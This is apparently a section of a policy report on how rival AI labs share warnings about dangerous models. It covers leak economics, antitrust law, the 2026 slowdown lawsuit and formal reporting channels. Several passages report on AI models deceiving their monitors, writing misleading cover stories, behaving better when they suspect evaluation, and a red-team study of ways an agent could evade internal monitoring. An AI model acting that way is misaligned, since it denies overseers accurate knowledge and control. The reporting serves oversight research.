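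In the earlier example, a single tip from a friend left the probability that the rumour was true at 24%, and checking a test environment was worthwhile above 10%. With these numbers, a rumour that is between 10% and 33% likely to be true should make a rival more careful without making it hurry. Three independent reports, which raised the probability to 92%, would justify both taking more care and speeding up.

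Technical detail narrows that gap. If a friend also explains how the other lab trained its model, the rival can catch up with less effort. Cutting the direct cost of speeding up from 2 to 1.2 lowers the threshold from 33% to about 7%, so even one doubtful tip would be enough. AI agents may also make speeding up easier, since a lab can now put thousands of them on a problem as soon as it hears that someone else has solved it. Leaking a method to one rival wouldn't produce Gan's result either, because it would bring two labs closer together without removing the prize for winning.

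A leak may also reveal more about a lab's progress than an official warning would. The rival in Ding's model discounts a public warning because advanced labs tend to withhold theirs. An employee who leaks doesn't bear all of the lab's losses, so they may speak up even when the lab is far ahead. If leaks came equally from labs at every stage, a confirmed leak would leave the rival 60% confident that the lab was well advanced, compared with 40% after a public warning, and the rival would certainly speed up. In practice, labs that are far ahead probably guard their secrets more closely, so the true figure may be between 40% and 60%.

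We also can't assume that a leak reduces risk just because someone chose to make it. Ding's guarantee holds because the lab that warns also bears the consequences of the pursuit that follows, but when an employee leaks, most of those consequences fall on the lab. A private tip also reaches a competitor without reaching most of the people who could fix vulnerable software, the reverse of Ding's confidential channel.

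Friendships between employees of different labs could still help in the way Fudenberg and Koh describe. If two labs have agreed to slow down, gossip shortens how long either could cheat unnoticed. But gossip deters cheating only if each lab expects the other to hear about it, and informal ties are too unpredictable for a lab to be sure of that.

The effect of a warning depends largely on who at the rival lab hears it. The chatbot rumour in 2022 reached Altman, who could order a launch. A safety researcher who hears about a dangerous model could check their own lab's test environments without telling executives why, so nobody with the power to speed up would learn that another lab was ahead. The researcher couldn't delay a training run this way, because they would have to give the executives a reason.

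## What does antitrust law let competing labs tell each other?

Antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, is much stricter about competitors acting together than about competitors talking. A researcher who hears about a rival's dangerous model and checks a test environment is almost certainly not breaking it. If the two labs then agreed to hold back their models, they might be committing a crime. Talking still carries some risk, because conversations can be evidence of joint action and some exchanges of information are illegal on their own, so company lawyers tend to be wary of any talk between competitors.

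### Agreements in restraint of trade

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, which forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Anyone bringing a case must first show an agreement, though it can be unwritten. A lab that decides on its own to slow down hasn't agreed to anything, even if it did so because of news about a rival. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must include facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar behavior by companies isn't enough by itself.

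A court next asks whether the agreement restrains trade unreasonably. Some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff first has to show harm to competition in a particular market. If the companies then show a benefit to competition, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved it in a less restrictive way.

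The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose a court found that an illegal agreement had cost each of 10 million subscribers $10. The labs would owe $300 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one lab. Even a 1% chance of owing that much is an expected cost of $3 million, which gives a company lawyer a reason to forbid a phone call to another lab even if the call is probably legal.

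### When exchanging information is illegal

In antitrust law, an information exchange occurs when one competitor passes competitively sensitive information to another. The Supreme Court case closest to gossip between friends is *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969). Eighteen companies made about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the southeastern United States. When one of them asked a competitor what it had last charged a particular customer, the competitor usually answered. The requests were irregular, and nobody had promised to charge the same price. The Court still found an agreement, because each company answered expecting to get an answer when it needed one. It held the exchange illegal because sharing prices tended to keep them uniform in a market with few dominant sellers and nearly identical products.

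In *Container*, competitors gave each other prices on request and expected the same in return. The engineers von Hippel studied traded help on much the same understanding. A single tip with nothing expected in return is different, but two friends who regularly keep each other informed could come close to the pattern in *Container*.

*United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) made the law less strict. Makers of plasterboard had phoned one another to check the prices they were offering customers. The Court said that such exchanges are not illegal per se and can make markets more competitive. Their effect depends mostly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. The Court also held that a criminal antitrust conviction requires proof of intent.

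In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court let a case go ahead against fourteen oil and petrochemical companies that had shared data on the salaries of managers and professional staff, even though the plaintiff didn't claim that they had agreed on what to pay. The court explained that sharing information is more likely to harm competition if the information is current or about the future, if it concerns identifiable companies, and if the public can't see it. The risk is also greater when the exchange is among a few dominant companies.

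All of these points weigh against sharing news of a dangerous capability milestone, because the news is recent, is about one identifiable lab, is secret, and circulates among a few competitors. But it isn't a price or a salary, and no court seems to have decided whether such a test result counts as competitively sensitive.

### Is safety a defence?

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. Under the rule of reason, companies can argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful.

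This is a serious obstacle for labs that want to slow a race because racing is dangerous. They could argue that more testing gives customers a better product, which benefits competition. It would be much harder for them to count the protection of people who never use the product as a benefit. Courts have not settled how far the idea of a better product extends to a reduced risk of catastrophe.

### When an employee's talk counts as the lab's

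A lab can be liable for what its staff do without permission. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. His manager had told him not to join a boycott of such suppliers. The appeals court that covers California, where many labs are based, still upheld the company's conviction. It reasoned that an employer can be responsible for acts within the scope of an employee's job even if those acts break the employer's rules.

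*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) extended this to people who merely appear to speak for an organisation. Volunteers on one of the society's committees, including an employee of a Hydrolevel competitor, produced an official-looking letter suggesting that Hydrolevel's boiler safety device was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though it had neither approved the letter nor gained from it.

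A tester who secretly tells a friend about a model is acting outside the job and against the lab's interests, so a court probably wouldn't treat the tip as the lab's act. A head of safety who phones a counterpart seems much more likely to be speaking for the lab. The lab that receives a tip may be in a weaker legal position than the lab it came from, because employees' jobs often include passing useful news about competitors to executives.

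### Five exchanges

The table applies these rules to five things people at rival labs might do. The ratings are judgements, because no court appears to have ruled on any of these exchanges between AI labs.

| Exchange | Is there an agreement between labs? | Likely treatment in the US | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend mentions that a model passed a danger threshold | Probably not, if it happens once and nobody expects a favour in return | Rule of reason, if a court finds an agreement at all | Low |
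| Two safety teams swap test methods | Yes | Rule of reason | Low |
| Staff share release dates | Probably, if they do it regularly | Rule of reason, but possible evidence of a secret deal on timing | Fairly high |
| Labs agree to delay a release | Yes | Possibly illegal per se | High |
| Employees of several labs petition the government together | Perhaps, but the petition itself is protected | Immune | Very low |

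Even if friends at competing labs swapped news of danger thresholds often enough to amount to an agreement, a plaintiff would have to show that it harmed competition. Harm would probably be hard to show if the listener's lab only repaired a test environment in response. The lab might instead speed up its own research, which is the reaction that worried us most in the models of AI races. That reaction is the least likely to cause antitrust trouble, because the lab would be competing harder, which antitrust law encourages.

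There is a public precedent for swapping test methods: in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks most collaboration of this kind would probably survive the rule of reason, but notes that testing a rival's unreleased model could reveal commercially sensitive information. A federal law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees the rule of reason for joint research done under a contract. Companies that notify the government of the research also limit their liability to actual losses instead of three times that amount. The law wouldn't cover a conversation between friends, because there is no contract.

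Release dates are riskier to share because they reveal future plans. Suppose a lab intends to release a model in January because it expects a rival to release one in February. If it learns that the rival won't be ready until June, it can wait until May, and customers get the model four months later. The lab's safety team might welcome the extra time for testing, but an antitrust court would first consider the harm to customers.

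This makes it harder to give a complete warning, because the recipient needs the release date to work out how long it has to prepare. In August 2026, a lab could have told a rival "Astra may be able to attack well-defended systems" with fairly little legal risk. Adding "and it comes out on 3 September" would have made the warning more useful but increased the legal risk.

An agreement to delay a release is the clearest problem, since it restricts output. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which labs would pause work on similar models when one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. He considers four versions:

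- If each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk.
- If the labs sign a contract to pause, a court might well find it illegal per se.
- If each lab makes a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause, the arrangement still looks like a joint restriction. But an independent auditor with objective tests would strengthen the case for using the rule of reason.
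- If a law requires the pause, complying with it doesn't break antitrust law.

Courts sometimes decline to condemn a kind of agreement per se when they have little experience with it, and they have none with agreements to pause AI development. But labs that got a rule-of-reason trial on this basis could still lose, as the engineers' case shows.

A proposal to collude can lead to legal action even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had described on a call with investors how a price war with its competitor could end. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude under a separate law against unfair competition. A researcher who tells a friend at a competing lab "we'd wait if you would" is making a similar offer, though a junior employee may have no authority to make it.

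Joint petitions to government carry much less antitrust risk. In the *Noerr* case of 1961, railways had campaigned together for laws that would hurt competing road hauliers, and the Supreme Court held that antitrust law doesn't cover genuine attempts to influence government. *Pacing the Frontier* is this kind of petition, since it asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI research. The protection wouldn't cover a private deal that the signers made while organising the petition.

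### The guidance that agencies withdrew

For many years, officials published conditions under which they would not normally challenge an information exchange. The best known of these safe harbours came from policy statements on health care, but companies in other industries used it too. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute, none could supply more than a quarter of the data behind any statistic, and it had to be impossible to identify any company from the results. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July.

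A warning about a dangerous model would have failed nearly all of these conditions, because it has to name the lab to be useful and may be worthless after three months.

In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. Those guidelines had safe harbours for groups with at most 20% of a market, and for joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it. Felstead doubts that either safe harbour would have helped the leading AI labs. But companies lost a published explanation of how officials would assess a collaboration. Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

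By August 2026, the agencies had asked for comments on a replacement but had issued no guidance on AI security, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In April, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted America to be a giant in AI, but warned companies about "information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

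A lab that wants to know whether its plans would draw an antitrust suit can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department may reply that it has no present intention of suing, that it would sue, or that it won't say. Even after a favourable reply, the department or a private plaintiff can still sue later. These letters often take months, so a lab with 27 days before a rival's release couldn't wait for one.

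Labs could, however, ask in advance for a letter about a standing procedure, then use the procedure when a warning arrives. In 2014 the Justice Department used such a letter to clear a platform for sharing reports of cyberattacks. Officials can also choose to work faster. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the antitrust agencies promised to answer requests about public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

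### The cybersecurity exemption

In 2014 the agencies found that lawyers had been advising companies not to share information about cyberattacks with competitors. The agencies issued a statement that antitrust law shouldn't stop legitimate sharing, and Congress then passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies don't violate antitrust law if they exchange information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes.

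The Act's original term ended in September 2025. It lapsed for about six weeks, and Congress then revived it with short extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. The exemption is in force now only if Congress has renewed the Act since then, so a lab should check before relying on it.

Even when in force, the exemption would cover only part of a warning about a dangerous AI model. If a model finds a flaw in widely used software, a lab could tell a competitor about the flaw. It is less clear that the exemption would let the lab reveal that its model is good at finding such flaws, and it would not cover news of a biological capability.

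### Stricter rules in Europe

EU competition law also requires some form of coordination. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, even a single disclosure of commercially sensitive information can be enough if a competitor accepts it, and the competitor need not reveal anything in return. The Commission then presumes that a recipient who stays in the market will take the information into account.

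Some exchanges are so likely to harm competition that the Commission doesn't need to prove any effect. The guidelines' examples include exchanges about future prices, business strategy, and features of future products that matter to consumers. Dangerous capabilities might be such features, since customers will pay for some of them, such as the ability to find software flaws. Whether a warning limited to the hazard would count is untested.

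A recipient can protect itself by saying clearly that it doesn't want the information or by reporting the contact to the authorities. Someone who hears about a dangerous model from a friend may therefore be legally safest ending the conversation. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, has its own similar guidance.

### The dispute of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the leading labs to slow down. He wrote that government mediation would help and certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company wouldn't wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

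On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They also argue that asking for a waiver showed that the companies knew they were coordinating. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They say the slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages and an injunction.

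According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation. They will have difficulty showing that the four companies agreed on anything more. Executives can support the same policy without promising one another anything, and the complaint has no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Lehane's statement may be the plaintiffs' most useful evidence because it confirms private contact, but several weeks of work on safety need not have included a deal to slow down. No court appears to have ruled on these questions yet.

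Officials in Washington have been suspicious of the labs' request for an antitrust exemption. FTC Chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose their own structure for safety talks.

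The two requests that Ferguson contrasts are compatible, since a lab might want joint limits until a law exists. But his suspicion is reasonable, because the companies that would benefit from an exemption are the market leaders, and a slowdown could protect their position. The sides also disagree about what the labs want. Amodei described a narrow waiver for certain conversations, whereas Law360 describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

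The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, would let companies exchange information about certain AI risks without telling the government first. The risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to such harms. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model to reduce these risks if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

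The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. A recipient would be protected only if it used the information for security and had internal controls against other uses. A lab that used a warning to speed up its own research would lose the exemption. Losing it may not deter the lab much, because speeding up research isn't an antitrust violation. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to increase the risks overall.

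The bill's protection for sharing information might extend to individual employees, because it uses the 2015 cybersecurity law's definition of who may share, which includes them. But the bill would remove only antitrust liability, so a tester who told a friend about a secret model could still lose their job or face a trade-secret suit.

The senators introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026). Google has publicly supported it. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in a version of the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The Schiff–Banks bill doesn't appear to have become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January.

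Antitrust specialists seem to prefer official guidance to a formal exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked experts whether labs that slow or coordinate their releases for safety reasons need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another cited the engineers' case as a reason agencies shouldn't weigh safety against competitive harm.

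The Chamber didn't publish a count of the answers or name the people it quoted. It also asked about coordinated releases, not warnings. An expert could oppose an exemption for a joint slowdown and still see no problem with one lab telling another about a dangerous test result.

Felstead proposed several remedies in 2025, before the dispute began. Congress could create an exemption for AI risks like the one for cybersecurity, or amend the joint research law to allow temporary pauses with a clear safety trigger. The agencies could write new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research, and invite labs to apply for business review letters. He thinks legislation would last longer but guidance would be quicker. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state government could also authorise coordination on safety. Under Supreme Court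 precedent, the state would have to adopt a clear policy of allowing this coordination and actively supervise what the companies do.

### How much the law deters warnings

Antitrust law seems to restrict joint action far more than warnings. A lab can usually tell a competitor about a hazard, and each lab can decide alone how to respond. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law permits more joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests.

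Fear of antitrust law may deter people more than the law itself does. Just Security reports that employees of leading labs often give their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify Chinese labs that train models on the outputs of American ones, and hadn't discussed how to stop them. The Just Security article comes from people who helped develop the proposal behind the Schiff–Banks bill, so they have a reason to stress the problem. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalry also keep labs apart. Antitrust law may sometimes be a convenient excuse for not helping a competitor.

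### Why a private chat may be riskier than a meeting

Banning official safety talks doesn't stop friends at rival labs from talking, and their private conversations may expose the labs to more legal risk. Suppose a safety researcher tells a friend at a rival lab about a dangerous test result, and a week later both labs postpone a release. Each lab may have had its own reasons, but a plaintiff who discovers the conversation can point to secret contact followed by matching delays, which is better evidence of an agreement than the delays alone. The friends may remember only that they talked about safety, and have no record to show that they never discussed release dates.

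If the same two researchers had met with their employers' approval, a lawyer could have limited the agenda to the hazard and how to test for it. Notes of the meeting would have shown that nobody mentioned prices or release dates. Each lab could also have kept the information away from the people who plan its products, and recorded its own reasons for any delay.

Supervision also creates legal risk. An approved meeting makes it easier to prove that the labs agreed to exchange information, and a plaintiff can demand the notes. A secret tip that leads to no change in either lab's products will probably never come to court. So the meeting is safer than a secret tip mainly for labs that may need to show their exchange was innocent, especially if both might delay a model afterwards.

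Messages between friends may also be less private than they seem. Companies have to preserve relevant evidence once they are being sued. For the defendants in *Buist*, that could include work-related messages on employees' own phones. Deleting messages to hide a tip could be obstruction of justice, even if the tip itself was legal.

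## What do the formal reporting channels catch, and how soon?

Labs have several authorised ways to pass on news that a friend might otherwise leak, some only a few months old. Most are triggered by an event, such as an accident or a product release, and very few by the discovery that a model can do something dangerous, which is the trigger an early warning needs.

| Channel | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline | Do rivals learn of it? |
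|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member labs tell one another | A lab's own choice | None | Yes, if they are members |
| California's SB 53, incidents | Labs tell a state office | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| California's SB 53, internal use | Large labs tell the same office | The calendar | Normally every three months | No |
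| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Labs tell a state office | The same two triggers | 72 hours for incidents (24 if lives are in imminent danger), normally three months for internal use | No |
| EU code of practice, incidents | Labs tell the European Commission and national authorities | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Not normally |
| EU code of practice, Model Reports | Labs tell the Commission's AI Office | A release | Before the release | Not normally |
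| Government testing agreements | Labs give American and British testers access to a model | Usually a coming release | Varies | Only if the testers publish |
| Embedded assessors | Outside evaluators working inside a lab tell the lab, then the public | The evaluators' findings | Varies | Once the evaluators publish |

### An agreement among rivals

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the only formal channel set up for labs to warn one another. The Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all signed the voluntary agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It lets them share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and about threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models. It also covers "capabilities of concern",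 which could cause large-scale harm to society, for instance those involving biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model acting on its own.

That definition covers most dangerous capability milestones, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to report them. If Google found that an unreleased model could help design a pathogen, it could tell the other five members the same day through a process their lawyers had already approved, or it could say nothing without breaking any promise.

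A warning sent through the Forum would not reach xAI or any Chinese lab, because none of them are members. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with other leading AI companies, and it is still exploring how to share with governments.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. A lab that sped up its research because of a warning would be breaking the agreement, but this would be hard to prove, since an executive who has learned that a rival is ahead can't ignore that when setting next year's budget.

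*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, reports that members have shared the kinds of information their agreement covers. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. None is a warning that a lab's unreleased model had become dangerous. Outsiders can't tell whether members have exchanged such warnings in confidence. The update gives no dates or numbers, and doesn't name the lab behind any report. The Forum's claim that sharing has led to concrete security improvements is plausible, but it comes from a body the labs support.

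The Forum has arranged some early notice between labs. It helped Anthropic and OpenAI notify researchers at other member firms when Anthropic was publishing research on jailbreaks and OpenAI was publishing reports on misuse of its models. These were like the friendly warnings that engineers trade, but given with the employer's permission, and they concerned hazards that the labs were going to make public anyway.

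### What the law makes labs report

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), labs must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
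- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A lab loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last item on the list can happen before anyone suffers harm. The Axios report's sources described models that wrote misleading cover stories for the people monitoring them. If a model did that during ordinary internal work, its lab might have to report it. But no item covers a model that is merely able to do something terrible, so OpenAI's finding about Astra on 6 August would not have required an incident report.

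A separate duty in SB 53 comes closer to covering capabilities. A large lab must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the lab gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing. This duty matters for models that a lab never releases, because other rules tend to apply only once a model is released.

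Three months is long compared with the lead times in recent cases. OpenAI, for example, released Astra 28 days after its finding. If a finding is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 91-day reporting cycle, the chance that a summary comes due within 28 days is 28/91, or about 31%. Even a summary that comes due in time only has to cover risks from internal use, so it could leave out an assessment of what criminals might do with Astra after its release.

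SB 53 exempts these documents from public-records requests, so competitors learn nothing from them. An earlier version of the bill would have made labs publish their assessments of internal models, but legislators replaced this with confidential summaries, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. In Ding's model, confidential reports like these don't set off pursuit. But they help only if the office acts on them. The office may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the law doesn't require it to, and doesn't give it power to stop a model.

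A large lab must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it releases a model. A rival that relied on these summaries might get no warning before the release.

New York's RAISE Act will cover the same four kinds of incident as California's law but give labs only 72 hours to report them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the 72 hours start when a lab decides that an incident has occurred, or earlier, if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a lab can't extend the deadline by delaying its decision. Large labs must also send summaries about internal use every three months, unless New York's office agrees to another schedule.

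The Forum worries that strict reporting duties could discourage voluntary warnings. If a lab told the other members that one of its models may have deceived its monitors, it could hardly claim under New York's reporting rules that it had no reason to believe this had happened. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the lab to tell nobody until it was sure. The concern is reasonable, although the Forum's members would themselves have to file the reports.

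Under these laws, both states must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, so someone who hears about an incident from a friend at another lab can pass it to an official. The offices must review reports from labs but may choose whether to review those from the public, so a secondhand account might wait.

The laws also forbid labs to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that falsely denies a rumour about a dangerous model now risks a fine of up to $1 million, so a denial is somewhat better evidence than it used to be. Labs can still legally decline to comment, and a listener learns as little from that as before.

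The laws may eventually produce the statistics that research on early warning lacks. Every year from 2027, California's office must publish anonymous totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York's must do the same from 2028. These totals will come far too late to warn anyone, and they will count incidents rather than capabilities.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Labs can show compliance by following a code of practice, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will presume that signatories comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the relevant chapter, on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, but the Act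 still applies to it.

Signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report before they put a model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as an account of the model, its risks and what the company has done about them. A regulator could learn of a dangerous capability from this report, but the requirement is tied to release, so a lab may never have to write one for a model it keeps for its own use. The Act also makes companies notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a certain amount of training computation. This notice can come early in development, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

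The code defines incidents more broadly than California does. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, it covers major cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone dies. First reports are due within 2 to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules only since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), so there is little experience of how quickly labs report in practice.

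### Government testers

A government that can test a model doesn't have to wait for a report. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give an American government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), by the Forum's director, cites a Guardian article reporting that Google, Microsoft and xAI made agreements with the Commerce Department in May 2026. So the government may hear about xAI's models even though the Forum's members don't.

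Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release too. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the testers may miss a problem that the lab's staff later see in everyday use.

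The American rules are hard to judge because the White House has kept an important part of them secret. On 1 August 2026 it finished a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before their release, but it has shown the framework only to selected companies. Outsiders can't check whether a lab that joins has to report a dangerous capability when it finds one, or only when it is preparing a release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations have asked for the framework to be published.

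Meserole told Congress in June that policymakers should not have been surprised by how good the latest models are at cyberattacks, because this followed a long trend. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. Most leading models reached around 80%, and Mythos reached 93%. The forecast implied a gain of roughly 2 points a month, so Mythos was about three months ahead of schedule.

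That was a good forecast, and anyone could have used it to prepare without a leak or a report. But a trend can't show which lab has a dangerous model now, and a three-month error is several times the 28 days between the Astra finding and its release. Meserole's argument also shows a weakness in the Forum's channel. The channel had existed for a year when Anthropic announced Mythos, and by his own account policymakers still knew little about how fast these capabilities were growing.

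### Evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026, two labs let outside evaluators work inside them. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

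A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These evaluators avoid the main weakness of most formal channels, which is that the lab decides what to report. They might see a worrying test result on the same day as the lab's staff, but outsiders learn only what remains after redactions. A lab could reasonably call a new model's score confidential, and the score may be the most important part of an early warning.

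An earlier project suggests how long publication takes. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for ways an AI agent could avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several, and also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the project began. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes the system as it stood on 21 July and came out on 22 October, 93 days later. OpenAI learned of the problems sooner and now monitors all those runs, but a rival lab with the same gap would have waited three months to read about it.

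METR now has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may learn about a hazard at one lab that also threatens the other. It could perhaps suggest a particular test to the second lab without explaining why, if its agreements allow that. Evaluators and staff will probably be careful about less official communication after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, who says the reason was how he had communicated with METR.

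### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

None of these arrangements gives someone who finds a dangerous capability one obvious place to report it. A proposal from June 2024 would create such a place, borrowing from the way security researchers report software flaws before publishing them. It has five steps:

1. A "finder" discovers that a model has a dangerous capability. The finder may work for the lab, an outside evaluator or a government, or may be an independent researcher.
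2. The finder tells the lab that built the model and a "coordinator", ideally a US government office with legal power to receive such reports.
3. The coordinator decides how serious the report is and sends it to the agency responsible for that kind of danger.
4. The agency checks the result and brings in "defenders", who could be other agencies, software companies, firms that make DNA to order, or other labs.
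5. The defenders prepare before the public, including any attackers, hears of the capability.

In the proposal's invented example, a lab finds partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The lab tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cybersecurity agency. The agency confirms the result, and the government and the lab then use the model to find and fix weaknesses. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little. This is a warning system because the finding starts the process before the lab has finished training the model.

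The proposal's first step, testing, largely exists. Labs, governments and outside organisations all test models, and more of them do so before release than in 2024. The second step, reporting, is patchy. President Biden's 2023 executive order made companies report certain test results to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some lab employees in California now have legal protection if they report a catastrophic risk, which nobody had when the proposal came out.

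No office acts as coordinator: California's emergency office can forward incident reports, but it doesn't collect reports of capabilities from every kind of finder. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose a federal centre through which leading labs and security agencies would exchange information about threats. They note that the Trump administration's plan for such a centre focuses on industries that use AI rather than the labs that build it. They add that the Forum's agreement doesn't include government and lacks the legal protection labs would need to share sensitive information.

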